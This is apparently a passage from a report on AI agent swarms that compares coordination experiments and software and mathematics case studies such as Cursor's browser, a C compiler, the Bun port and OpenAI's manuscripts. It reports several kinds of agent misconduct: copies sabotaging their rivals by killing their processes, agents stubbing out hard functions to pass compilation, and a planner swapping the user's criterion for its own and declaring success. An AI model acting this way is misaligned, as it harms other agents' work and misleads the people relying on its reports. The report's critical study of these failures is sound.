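In most of these experiments, the agents could work on fairly separate pieces or copy a better solution in full. Ordinary software is harder because its parts depend on one another and keep changing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of up to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository.

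One study compared five models and three prompts. The first prompt only told the agents to form teams, the second listed teams such as programming, art and play-testing, and the third made one agent the chief executive. The results depended heavily on the model and little on the prompt.

In swarms of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests to merge code and Claude Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned the work. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because they avoided files that other agents were editing. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share of their requests while also working together on the same files. For every model, the share of requests merged fell as the swarm grew from 10 agents to 80.

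All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were incomprehensible, and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste and says they still need a lot of human direction. Better coordination did not produce a better game. Merge rate measures only whether agents can combine their code, and nobody had given the swarm a test for whether a game is fun.

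The same study includes a task that suits swarms much better. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings, with a separate agent as the final judge. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents working alone, each assigned one part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the directories assigned to the lone agents. Inside those directories, the two methods found roughly the same number per token, so the swarm's advantage came largely from choosing where to look.

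### Copies that make the same choices

Agents that share a model, a prompt and a starting point tend to do the same thing. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a swarm to have each member build something impressive, more than half chose a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that renders images by simulating light. These agents could communicate but still ran into similar failures.

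Such behaviour can overload a shared resource. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and many wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. To avoid this problem, Agensh staggers its launch, and Park and colleagues instruct each agent in their prompt to begin with a different approach.

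Groups can also fail to use what only one member knows. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two investments. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that favoured the right option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Each model took the test 400 times.

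This may be the most worrying of these results for merger analysis, because it suggests that the two agents in the theory section's example, one with the customer's contract and the other with the accounts, could discuss the deal and still miss the danger.

Anthropic tested conflicting instructions by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested began by sabotaging their rivals, for example by disabling accounts or repeatedly killing the others' processes. Claude Mythos 5 agents eventually reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. A company could create the same situation by accident if its departments gave agents incompatible instructions.

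### Managers, roles and reviews

Because models differ so much in how well they cooperate, many developers try to design the cooperation for them. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of coordinating agents across 260 configurations, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget constant. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, the effect of coordination ranged from large gains to large losses, depending on the task.

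*AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026), from the University of Hong Kong, uses a planning model to put together a team before work begins. The model must justify each role by stating what the project would lose without it. Every piece of work has an assigned agent, a required output, conditions for accepting that output and a supervisor who reviews it. Work that depends on another piece cannot start until the supervisor has accepted that piece. If the swarm were converting old accounts, for instance, the agent writing the tax reports would have to wait for an approved version of the code that reads the files. A supervisor who finds a fault returns the piece to the same agent with instructions for fixing it.

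On LongCLI-Bench, a set of 20 long programming tasks, AutoSwarm raised the success rates of three models by 10, 12.5 and 15 percentage points over single agents. That is two to three more tasks out of 20, averaged over two runs. AutoSwarm also gained about six points on investment-banking tasks.

The more informative test used Plancraft, a simulation of crafting in the game Minecraft. The agent has to make an item from given materials or recognise that this is impossible. The researchers ran each arrangement once on 117 problems, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

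| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 87 |
| Separate agents that exchange no messages | 82 |
| AutoSwarm without required outputs and acceptance conditions | 82 |
| AutoSwarm without the supervisor's review | 72 |
| Single agent in OpenAI's Codex | 71 |
| Codex with its built-in sub-agents | 69 |
| Coordinator and three members who also talk to one another | 61 |
| Coordinator and three members | 57 |
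| Group discussion followed by a vote | 46 |

Three common ways of organising a team did worse than one agent working alone. Separate agents that exchanged no messages did nearly as well as AutoSwarm. The difference was five problems in a single run, which is weak evidence that AutoSwarm's more elaborate design is better. A crafting problem is a short chain of moves that all change the same stock of materials, so there is little work to divide among agents and they can easily confuse one another. The review step made the largest difference, and without it AutoSwarm lost almost all of its advantage over a single agent.

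In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) first examined what goes wrong when single agents work on 45 command-line tasks, using GPT-5.5 to label each step. As an agent worked, the number of earlier steps in its context grew from about 5 to about 30, while the number it needed for its current step grew only from 1.4 to 3. This is some of the most direct evidence for the crowded context described in the theory section. Attempts with the most checking succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the least, although agents may check more when they have something that works.

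In the six team designs that Shen and colleagues tried, agents went off track two to five times as often as the single agent, although having separate contexts should have helped. They nearly always did so by repeating something the team had already tried. Between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. Newly started agents often lacked background, and in some designs their first two steps failed more than twice as often as later ones. All the designs had fixed roles or communication patterns, so the results provide little evidence about teams whose agents organise themselves.

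A manager can also be a bottleneck. Wang and colleagues replaced the shared forum in their teams of ten with one agent that assigned work and collected reports. On the three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than both self-organised teams and separate agents. On one of these, a groundwater problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while self-organised teams averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about one another's findings only through it.

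Manager agents do better when their workers don't need to communicate with one another. Web search is the usual example. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% with several agents, in a comparison by R&D World (2026). The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic search test in which Claude Opus gained about 12 points by directing cheap Haiku agents. Opus was also a much better manager than Claude Sonnet with the same workers.

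The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a study of text-based reasoning in which teams helped weaker models more than stronger ones. Teams also beat single agents when the researchers had badly corrupted the input text. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that were already easy for the model but still clearly helped on hard ones. As models improve, teams may therefore become unnecessary for today's projects but remain useful if customers move on to harder ones.

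### Training agents to work together

Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that hand-written agent roles would disappear as models learned by trial and error when to start another agent and how to divide the work. At the time, Anthropic's Claude Research product had separate prompts for a search agent and a citation agent, and its instructions specified how many agents to start. Epoch AI compared such prompting to telling early models to "think step by step", which became unnecessary once companies had trained models to reason.

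Kimi Agent Swarm, a product of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a partial move in this direction, though it still has a central planner. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator to decide during a task how many agents it needs. According to BestHub's *Claude Opus 4.6 Unveils ‘Swarm’ Agent Teams*, the system can run up to 100 agents at once and, on large searches, shortens the longest chain of sequential steps by a factor of 3 to 4.5. This is a gain in speed, reported by the company itself.

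OpenAI has gone further by training models alongside other agents and letting them create their own structure. At its 2025 developer conference, the company was still presenting multi-agent systems as formal hierarchies. According to Understanding AI, Brown mainly credits the change since then to models becoming more general and capable, so it is hard to tell how much the training alongside other agents contributed.

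Anthropic's game experiment gives some indirect support for training, because changing the model affected cooperation far more than changing the organisation chart. But the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways. Design also still matters, since two versions of Cursor's harness performed very differently with the same model. On Plancraft, Codex solved two fewer problems with its built-in sub-agents than it did alone.

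A cleaner experiment would train a copy of a model to work with other agents, then run the original and the copy in the same harness with the same budget. Varying the size of the swarm would also help, but it is expensive. According to Brown, OpenAI had not tried the Navier–Stokes problem with 1,000 agents because of the cost.

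## Case reports: large software built by swarms

Most experiments in the previous section lasted only hours. A few swarms have worked for days or weeks on one large program, and the engineers who ran them have published accounts. These accounts give the most detail about projects that would otherwise take a team months, but most come from companies that sell AI models or programming tools. Companies are more likely to publish successes, and we don't know how many similar attempts failed. The programs were also unusually well specified, since a browser has to follow public standards and a compiler has to produce programs that run correctly.

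### Cursor's web browser

In January 2026, Cursor reported that a swarm had built a web browser, FastRender, in the programming language Rust. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the company's first swarms, which had no managers. Agents claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them did the work of two or three. That corresponds to a parallel exponent of 0.23 to 0.37.

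Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents began avoiding hard problems and making small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature. Progress resumed when Cursor switched to separate planners and workers, with a judge agent deciding at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

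Agents of equal rank do not always stall. Sixteen such agents wrote Anthropic's C compiler, also using locks, and Microsoft's Agensh coordinated as many as 1,024. The compiler agents wrote a separate lock file for each task, so they did not queue for a single file, and the failing tests gave them an obvious list of next tasks. Differences between the models may also have mattered.

The longest browser run lasted about a week. In an interview reported in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin put the peak at about 2,000 agents, with roughly 300 on each machine. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. The agents had the official web standards in their repository, and they compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. The Rust compiler also caught many mistakes.

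Cursor allowed agents to save code that did not compile. Lin explained that agents would have spent too much time waiting for one another if every change had to be perfect. He said the errors were small, other agents fixed them within a few changes, and the error rate stayed stable.

This policy probably explains much of the dispute that followed. The pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. The developer then checked 100 earlier saved versions, found none that compiled cleanly, and objected in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that Cursor had implied a working prototype without providing one that anybody could run. Wilson Lin replied on the forum Hacker News that the harness sometimes left the code incomplete but did converge, and he added a newer version that fixed the build. If thousands of changes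 arrive every hour and a steady share contain errors, there may never be a moment when the whole program compiles. Agensh reduces this risk by banning new features near the end of a run.

A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page. All three were slow but usable. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, did not work because an agent had switched off the unfinished engine. Cursor engineer Jonas Nelle said in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) that he would not replace Chrome with the browser.

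The other dispute was about originality. Cursor's chief executive had said the rendering engine was "from-scratch" and included a custom engine for JavaScript. The Hacker News commenter nindalf pointed out that the project's list of libraries included an existing JavaScript engine and components from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started. Another commenter answered that FastRender used Servo's code only for a few jobs, such as splitting HTML into its parts. Lin agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves and began removing those. He had never specified which libraries the agents could use. One agent had brought in the JavaScript engine as a stopgap while others were still writing the custom one.

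Besides borrowing libraries, agents can copy a design. Software Improvement Group, a consultancy, quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who found that the agents used Servo and Google's Chromium as guides in their planning documents. The browser was therefore not strictly built from scratch, although the swarm apparently wrote much of the page layout and drawing code.

Claims about the size of the swarm's browser range from over one million lines, in Lin's post, to more than three million, in the chief executive's. Neither figure is a good measure of quality. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes another browser, which embedding-shapes built in three days with a single agent after the dispute. It has 20,000 lines, uses no outside Rust libraries and displays ordinary pages. This is not a controlled comparison, because a person guided that agent throughout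 and the two browsers probably differ in scope. Still, it suggests that much of the swarm's code was unnecessary for displaying a simple page.

The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* lists other large Cursor projects in progress, including a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million lines of code and an Excel clone with 1.6 million, but gives no results for either. Cursor's agents also spent more than three weeks moving the company's own product from one interface framework to another. The new code passed the automated tests, but Lin said it still needed careful human review.

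### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini describes a smaller swarm with a more demanding verifier. In February 2026 he reported that sixteen Claude Opus 4.6 agents without internet access had written a C compiler in Rust over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions. The project used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, and cost just under $20,000.

The compiler has about 100,000 lines. It can build the Linux 6.9 kernel (the core of the operating system) for three processor families, as well as large programs such as FFmpeg and the database PostgreSQL. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites, a strong result that would still count as a failure in SWE-Marathon, where a single mismatch fails the attempt.

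Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests. He collected test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. The agents would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got a fixed sample, which made it easy to notice when something had broken, and the samples differed between agents so that together they still covered all the tests. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

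The agents could easily divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each could pick a different one. The Linux kernel was harder to divide because it was a single pass-or-fail test. All sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so together they effectively achieved no more than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files compiled with the agents' compiler, and recompiling some of those with GCC narrowed it down. Different agents could then work on different files. GCC had already provided a reference for correct behaviour, and it now also let the agents split a task they could not divide before.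 In terms of Amdahl's law, a better verifier reduced the serial share of the project.

Some bugs appeared only when two particular files went through the new compiler together, so the agents still had to search for such pairs.

Carlini reports several limits:

- To start Linux on ordinary PC processors, the compiler must produce a small piece of 16-bit code. Its version came to more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. The compiler therefore calls GCC for this step, which Carlini describes as cheating.
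- The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. He used GCC's in the demonstration.
- The programs it produces run more slowly than those from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.
- The compiler cannot build every project, and its code is well below the standard of an expert Rust programmer.

He tried hard to remove some of these limits and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Near the end he had to add stricter automatic checks to stop this. More agent time no longer reliably improved the program, at least with that model.

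Outsiders could inspect the code. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed it and was generally impressed (Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, worries that programmers will see the tests pass and release software that no person has checked.

### SQLite from its manual

Cursor's SQLite experiment of July 2026 is the most informative of these cases, because it compares the old and new versions of the harness on the same task. The swarm had to rewrite SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, with no source code, tests, internet access or copy of SQLite to run. Agents in MirrorCode and the Agensh experiments, by contrast, could check their output against the original program.

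Cursor scored the results with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know about the suite, so it served as a held-out test. After each run, people also read the code to look for shortcuts and for parts that the swarm had neglected because the tests did not cover them. Although the agents were not given SQLite's source code, the task was probably not entirely new to the models, because the code is public and they have probably seen it during training.

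Lin reports results for four combinations of models. In two, a single model, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, did both the planning and the work. In the other two, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 planned, and Cursor's cheaper model Composer 2.5 did the work. The new harness scored higher with all four, and all four later passed the whole suite.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Score by four hours, all combinations | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
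| Changes saved in two hours, Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 planning | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 planning | 19,013 | 4,645 |

The old harness's scores include the Grok 4.5 run that Cursor paused early, so the lowest score may understate what that harness could do in four hours. The difference in code size is more informative. With Fable 5 planning, both harnesses eventually passed every query, but the old one needed 6.5 times as much code. The test results don't show this difference, but a programmer maintaining the two databases would notice it.

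Passing the suite also does not make the new program a replacement for SQLite. The suite checks whether queries return the right results, but a business would also want to know whether the database is fast enough and whether it loses data if the power fails during a write.

### Where 70,000 conflicts came from

In the old Grok 4.5 run, conflicts were most frequent in the largest files. In the worst case, 1,173 agents had edited a single file. Each added only a little, and no agent was responsible for keeping the file small. As the file grew, more agents needed it, and conflicts kept becoming more frequent.

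In January, Lin wrote that workers on Cursor's browser project pushed their changes "with minimal conflicts" and could resolve the remaining ones themselves. In July, he wrote that workers were bad at resolving conflicts. A browser may be easier to divide among agents than a database, since one group can work on fonts while another works on page layout. Lin's change of view is still a reason not to generalise from a single successful project.

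The new harness has a separate remedy for each problem Cursor identified. When a worker reports that a file has become too large, the system blocks further changes to it until an outside agent has split it. The neutral agent described earlier handles the remaining conflicts.

The three competing SQL packages, by contrast, arose because their planners had no information about one another. Planners must now make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and must divide the work so that no two delegated parts involve the same decision.

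Planners that did know about one another sometimes kept reversing each other's changes. Merge tools cannot settle a disagreement about design, so Cursor introduced its shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision links to the decision's document, and the compiler checks that the link is valid. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the links show which code has to change.

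Agents were also too cautious about changing the core of the program, which Lin attributes to their experience of working in people's codebases. Cursor gave them permission to break it. An agent changes the core and leaves a comment explaining why, and everything that relied on the old design then fails to compile. Other agents meet these errors, read the comment and update their own parts, so nobody has to work out in advance which agents to notify.

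Two further changes support the whole swarm. Agents maintain a short "Field Guide" of things that surprised them, and the harness gives every new agent the guide's index. Cursor also replaced Git with its own system for tracking changes, which has handled peaks of 1,000 changes a second. The SQLite run hardly needed that capacity because the new Grok 4.5 swarm saved only about 1,000 changes in its first two hours.

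Cursor introduced these remedies together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Cursor had also wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but left it out because the model went into runaway spirals and there was no time to adjust the prompts. The new harness evidently still needs some tuning for each model.

### What the SQLite runs cost

The cheapest of the four combinations, with Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as workers, cost $1,339. Using GPT-5.5 for both roles cost $10,565. Nearly all of the difference came from the workers, which cost $411 in the cheaper run and $9,373 in the other. The remaining cost, for planning, was about $930 with Opus 4.8 and $1,190 with GPT-5.5.

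Lin concludes that only a few decisions in a large project need the best models, and that cheap models can do the rest if the instructions are detailed enough. Cursor sells Composer, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the cost gap is large and quality was similar by the one measure available. The choice of planner also affects the workers' costs, and the effect is hard to predict. Planning with Fable 5 cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8, but its workers used several times as many tokens, so the whole run cost much more.

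None of these figures includes the salaries of the engineers who spent months improving the harness. Cursor published the database from a fifth run for outsiders to inspect. Opus 4.8 did everything in that run, and Cursor graded the run only informally. Lin says the database looks great at first glance but that nobody at Cursor has analysed it in depth.

### Moving Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its developers had written it mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes had caused many crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler prevents most errors of this kind. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought the project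 in 2025. He used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

At its peak the swarm had 64 agents. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours in total. If all 64 agents had worked day and night, their total would have been just under 17,000 hours, so the swarm probably saved elapsed time without reducing the total hours worked.

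Sumner planned the work and supervised it closely. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and agents turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and looked for problems.

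His main rule was to correct the process instead of the code. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began undoing one another's work with Git commands that affect the whole project, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

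Each change went through two reviewers, who saw only the change and had instructions to assume it was wrong. The compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the 64 agents. Finally, the swarm ran Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks and does not depend on the language Bun is written in. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

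The tests missed some regressions (features that used to work but broke). Sumner lists 19 known ones, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the agents had translated a check that also registered a file for live updating. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users receive, so the feature worked for the developers but broke for some users. A reviewer comparing the Zig and Rust code line by line could easily overlook this.

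The Bun case is the strongest evidence here that a swarm's work can survive real use. Anthropic has shipped the new Bun inside Claude Code, its programming tool, since June 2026. Willison (2026) supports this, having found an unreleased version number in his own copy. Sumner reports 128 fixed bugs, lower memory use and speed gains of 2% to 5%, but these results come from his own tests, and he has an interest in both Bun and Claude succeeding.

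The conditions were also very favourable. Sumner had written the original program, its design had settled over five years, and the swarm had the old source code and an excellent test suite. He kept the Rust version so close to the original that his team could still understand it.

### Projects started from a few sentences

In *TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the user writes only 20 to 80 words about what to build and how to recognise success, which is closer to what a customer might do. The system received four projects and no further help.

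TheBotCompany has three permanent manager agents, for planning, execution and verification, which hire and dismiss worker agents as the project changes. The planner sets a milestone and the number of working cycles allowed for it. If the verifier rejects the result, the team gets half as many cycles to repair it, and the number halves again after each further rejection until the planner has to reconsider. The workers take turns instead of working in parallel, so TheBotCompany is not strictly a swarm, and it tests the organisation of a long project more than the speed of a large group.

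| Project | Time | Cost | Milestones | Results rejected by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of Apple's M2 processor | 49.1 hours | $527 | 12 | 5.3% |
| Database in Python | 2.6 hours | $33 | 4 | 0% |
| LaTeX typesetting program in Rust | 62.9 hours | $700 | 95 | 18.6% |
| Python interpreter in C++ | 27.8 hours | $261 | 53 | 0% |

The agents declared success in all four cases, but for the typesetting program they had changed the criterion. The user had asked for PDF files byte-for-byte identical to those of other LaTeX programs. The planner decided this was impossible and substituted a measure of how closely the pages resembled those of the standard program, pdflatex. The final average score was 99.21%.

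The substitution was sensible, and many customers would have accepted it. But the system then judged its work by a goal it had chosen itself, and a customer who needed identical files would have received a failed project marked as complete.

The same project shows how memory can fail over a long run. The planner kept a list of approaches that had made the pages worse. One entry described a technique for paragraphs, so the planner thought the technique was safe to try on section headings, where it also failed. Three milestones later, the planner proposed a variant for headings again, and the verifier rejected it. The planner then gave up trying to improve the pages further.

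Lyu and colleagues argue that two of these projects had no public program to copy, since nobody had released an accurate M2 simulator or a Rust typesetting program of this quality. Both still had correct output to compare against, namely the timings of a real processor for the simulator and the pages from pdflatex for the typesetting program. The agents had to work out more of the design themselves than in the Bun port, but a computer could measure the result in all three projects. Each project ran only once, so another run might have gone quite differently.

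The only comparison with a single agent uses five hard benchmark problems. With both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, TheBotCompany averaged 53.2 points out of 80 for working code, against 43.6 for Claude Code. On one problem with a compact solution, TheBotCompany scored 62.9 and the single agent got the full 80. TheBotCompany used about 1.65 times as many output tokens per submission, so some of its advantage may come from doing more work.

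### Rebuilding, deciding and maintaining

These swarms mostly built things that people had already defined. The SQLite manual records thousands of decisions its authors made over many years, such as what a query should return when data is missing. Lin expects that good descriptions of what customers want will become the scarce part of software development. Without one, disputes can follow. The instruction for the browser did not mention libraries, which led to weeks of argument about whether the agents had done what Cursor claimed.

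Where nobody had written such a description, as in Anthropic's game experiment, the results were much worse.

These cases provide little evidence about maintenance. Carlini's agents struggled to add features without breaking old ones. Bun has done better, with people still in charge. A testing program now feeds it random input around the clock and passes any faults to Claude, which proposes repairs for people to review. This process had produced about 15 proposals by July. It is too early to know whether a large program that agents designed themselves can adapt to years of changing requirements.

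| | Browser | C compiler | SQLite | Bun | TheBotCompany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | New browser in Rust | Compiler able to build Linux | Database from an 835-page manual | Translation from Zig to Rust | Four programs from short descriptions |
| Agents | About 2,000 at peak | 16 | Number at one time not published | 64 at peak | Three managers, workers in turn |
| Duration | About a week | Two weeks | Four hours to reach 73–85%, longer for 100% | 11 days | 2.6 to 62.9 hours each |
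| Cost | Not published | Just under $20,000 | $1,339 to $10,565 | About $165,000 | $33 to $700 each |
| Human part | Instructions at the start, no steering | Design of tests and special roles | Design of the harness, review afterwards | Three hours of planning, close monitoring | Short description only |
| Verifier | Compiler, web standards, screenshots | Test suites and GCC | Reviewing agents, then a hidden test suite | Compiler, reviewing agents, existing test suite | Verification manager, benchmarks, reference output |
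| Result | Displays some real pages | Builds Linux, passes 99% of most suites | Passes the whole hidden suite | Passes all tests, in daily use | Agents declared all four successful |
| Known defects | Broken builds, no JavaScript, borrowed parts | Slow output, missing 16-bit code, frequent regressions | None published, but no deep analysis of the code | 19 regressions, since fixed | Typesetting output not identical |

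## Case reports: research in mathematics and the sciences

The largest results from agent swarms so far are in mathematics, where checking is easiest because a computer can verify formal proofs. Laboratory experiments may take months to repeat.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed within a finite time. They call this breakdown a singularity. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each.

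On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a singularity can form. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. The total energy stays finite throughout.

OpenAI's staff had begun a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that somebody else had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They gave groups of agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier related ones. For Navier–Stokes, they assigned some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

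The agents first succeeded on an easier problem. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched the agents to a more fully trained version of the model, and used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof 88 hours after the start. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

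The agents therefore organised their own work, but people decided where to concentrate the effort. Other mathematicians had already done much of the groundwork. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relies heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one with a singularity. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth, which the prize problem does not allow, so the remaining step was to remove that defect. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

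### What a Lean proof guarantees

A Lean proof begins with a formal statement of the theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. The kernel either accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 evaluates to 0. A formal statement that overlooks this may be true but differ from the original problem. If a statement includes conditions that nothing can satisfy, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Reviewers should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own.

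This review can be short even when the proof is long, because reviewers need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. One of OpenAI's October results has a 199-page proof but a nine-line formal statement, whose central definition comes from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. A theorem about objects that the library does not contain needs new definitions, any of which could be wrong.

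For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI published a human-readable paper alongside the Lean code, but the two do not match. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean version often makes stronger assumptions than the paper does. For example, Lemma 8.6 is an intermediate result that limits how sharply a function can vary. To reach the same conclusion, the Lean version needs information about one more derivative of the input than the paper does.

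A lemma with stronger assumptions is easier to prove. The Lean proof as a whole can still be correct if the rest of it establishes the extra assumptions, and the kernel checks that it does. But the certificate does not show that the lemma in the paper is true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. This is awkward for mathematicians who want to learn from the result, because the version they can read is not the one that Lean checked.

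### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related problems. It had given its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) is the most detailed early analysis. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to check than general proofs.

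The most striking claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. The new proof, the 199-page one with the nine-line statement, excludes them from the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

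Complete Lean certificates accompany 42% of the results. When Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other results depend on ordinary review, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may contain errors. If about 3,600 attempts failed and an informal check missed 2% of the failures, about 72 wrong results would pass.

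OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had borrowed from it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The small share withdrawn is not an estimate of the true error rate, because mathematicians had barely begun to read the papers.

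The withdrawals show how an error can spread when new results build on one another. Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. If those two results and the new argument each have an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that the whole proof is right is 73%. Software swarms have the same problem when agents build on unchecked code.

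### Was the swarm necessary?

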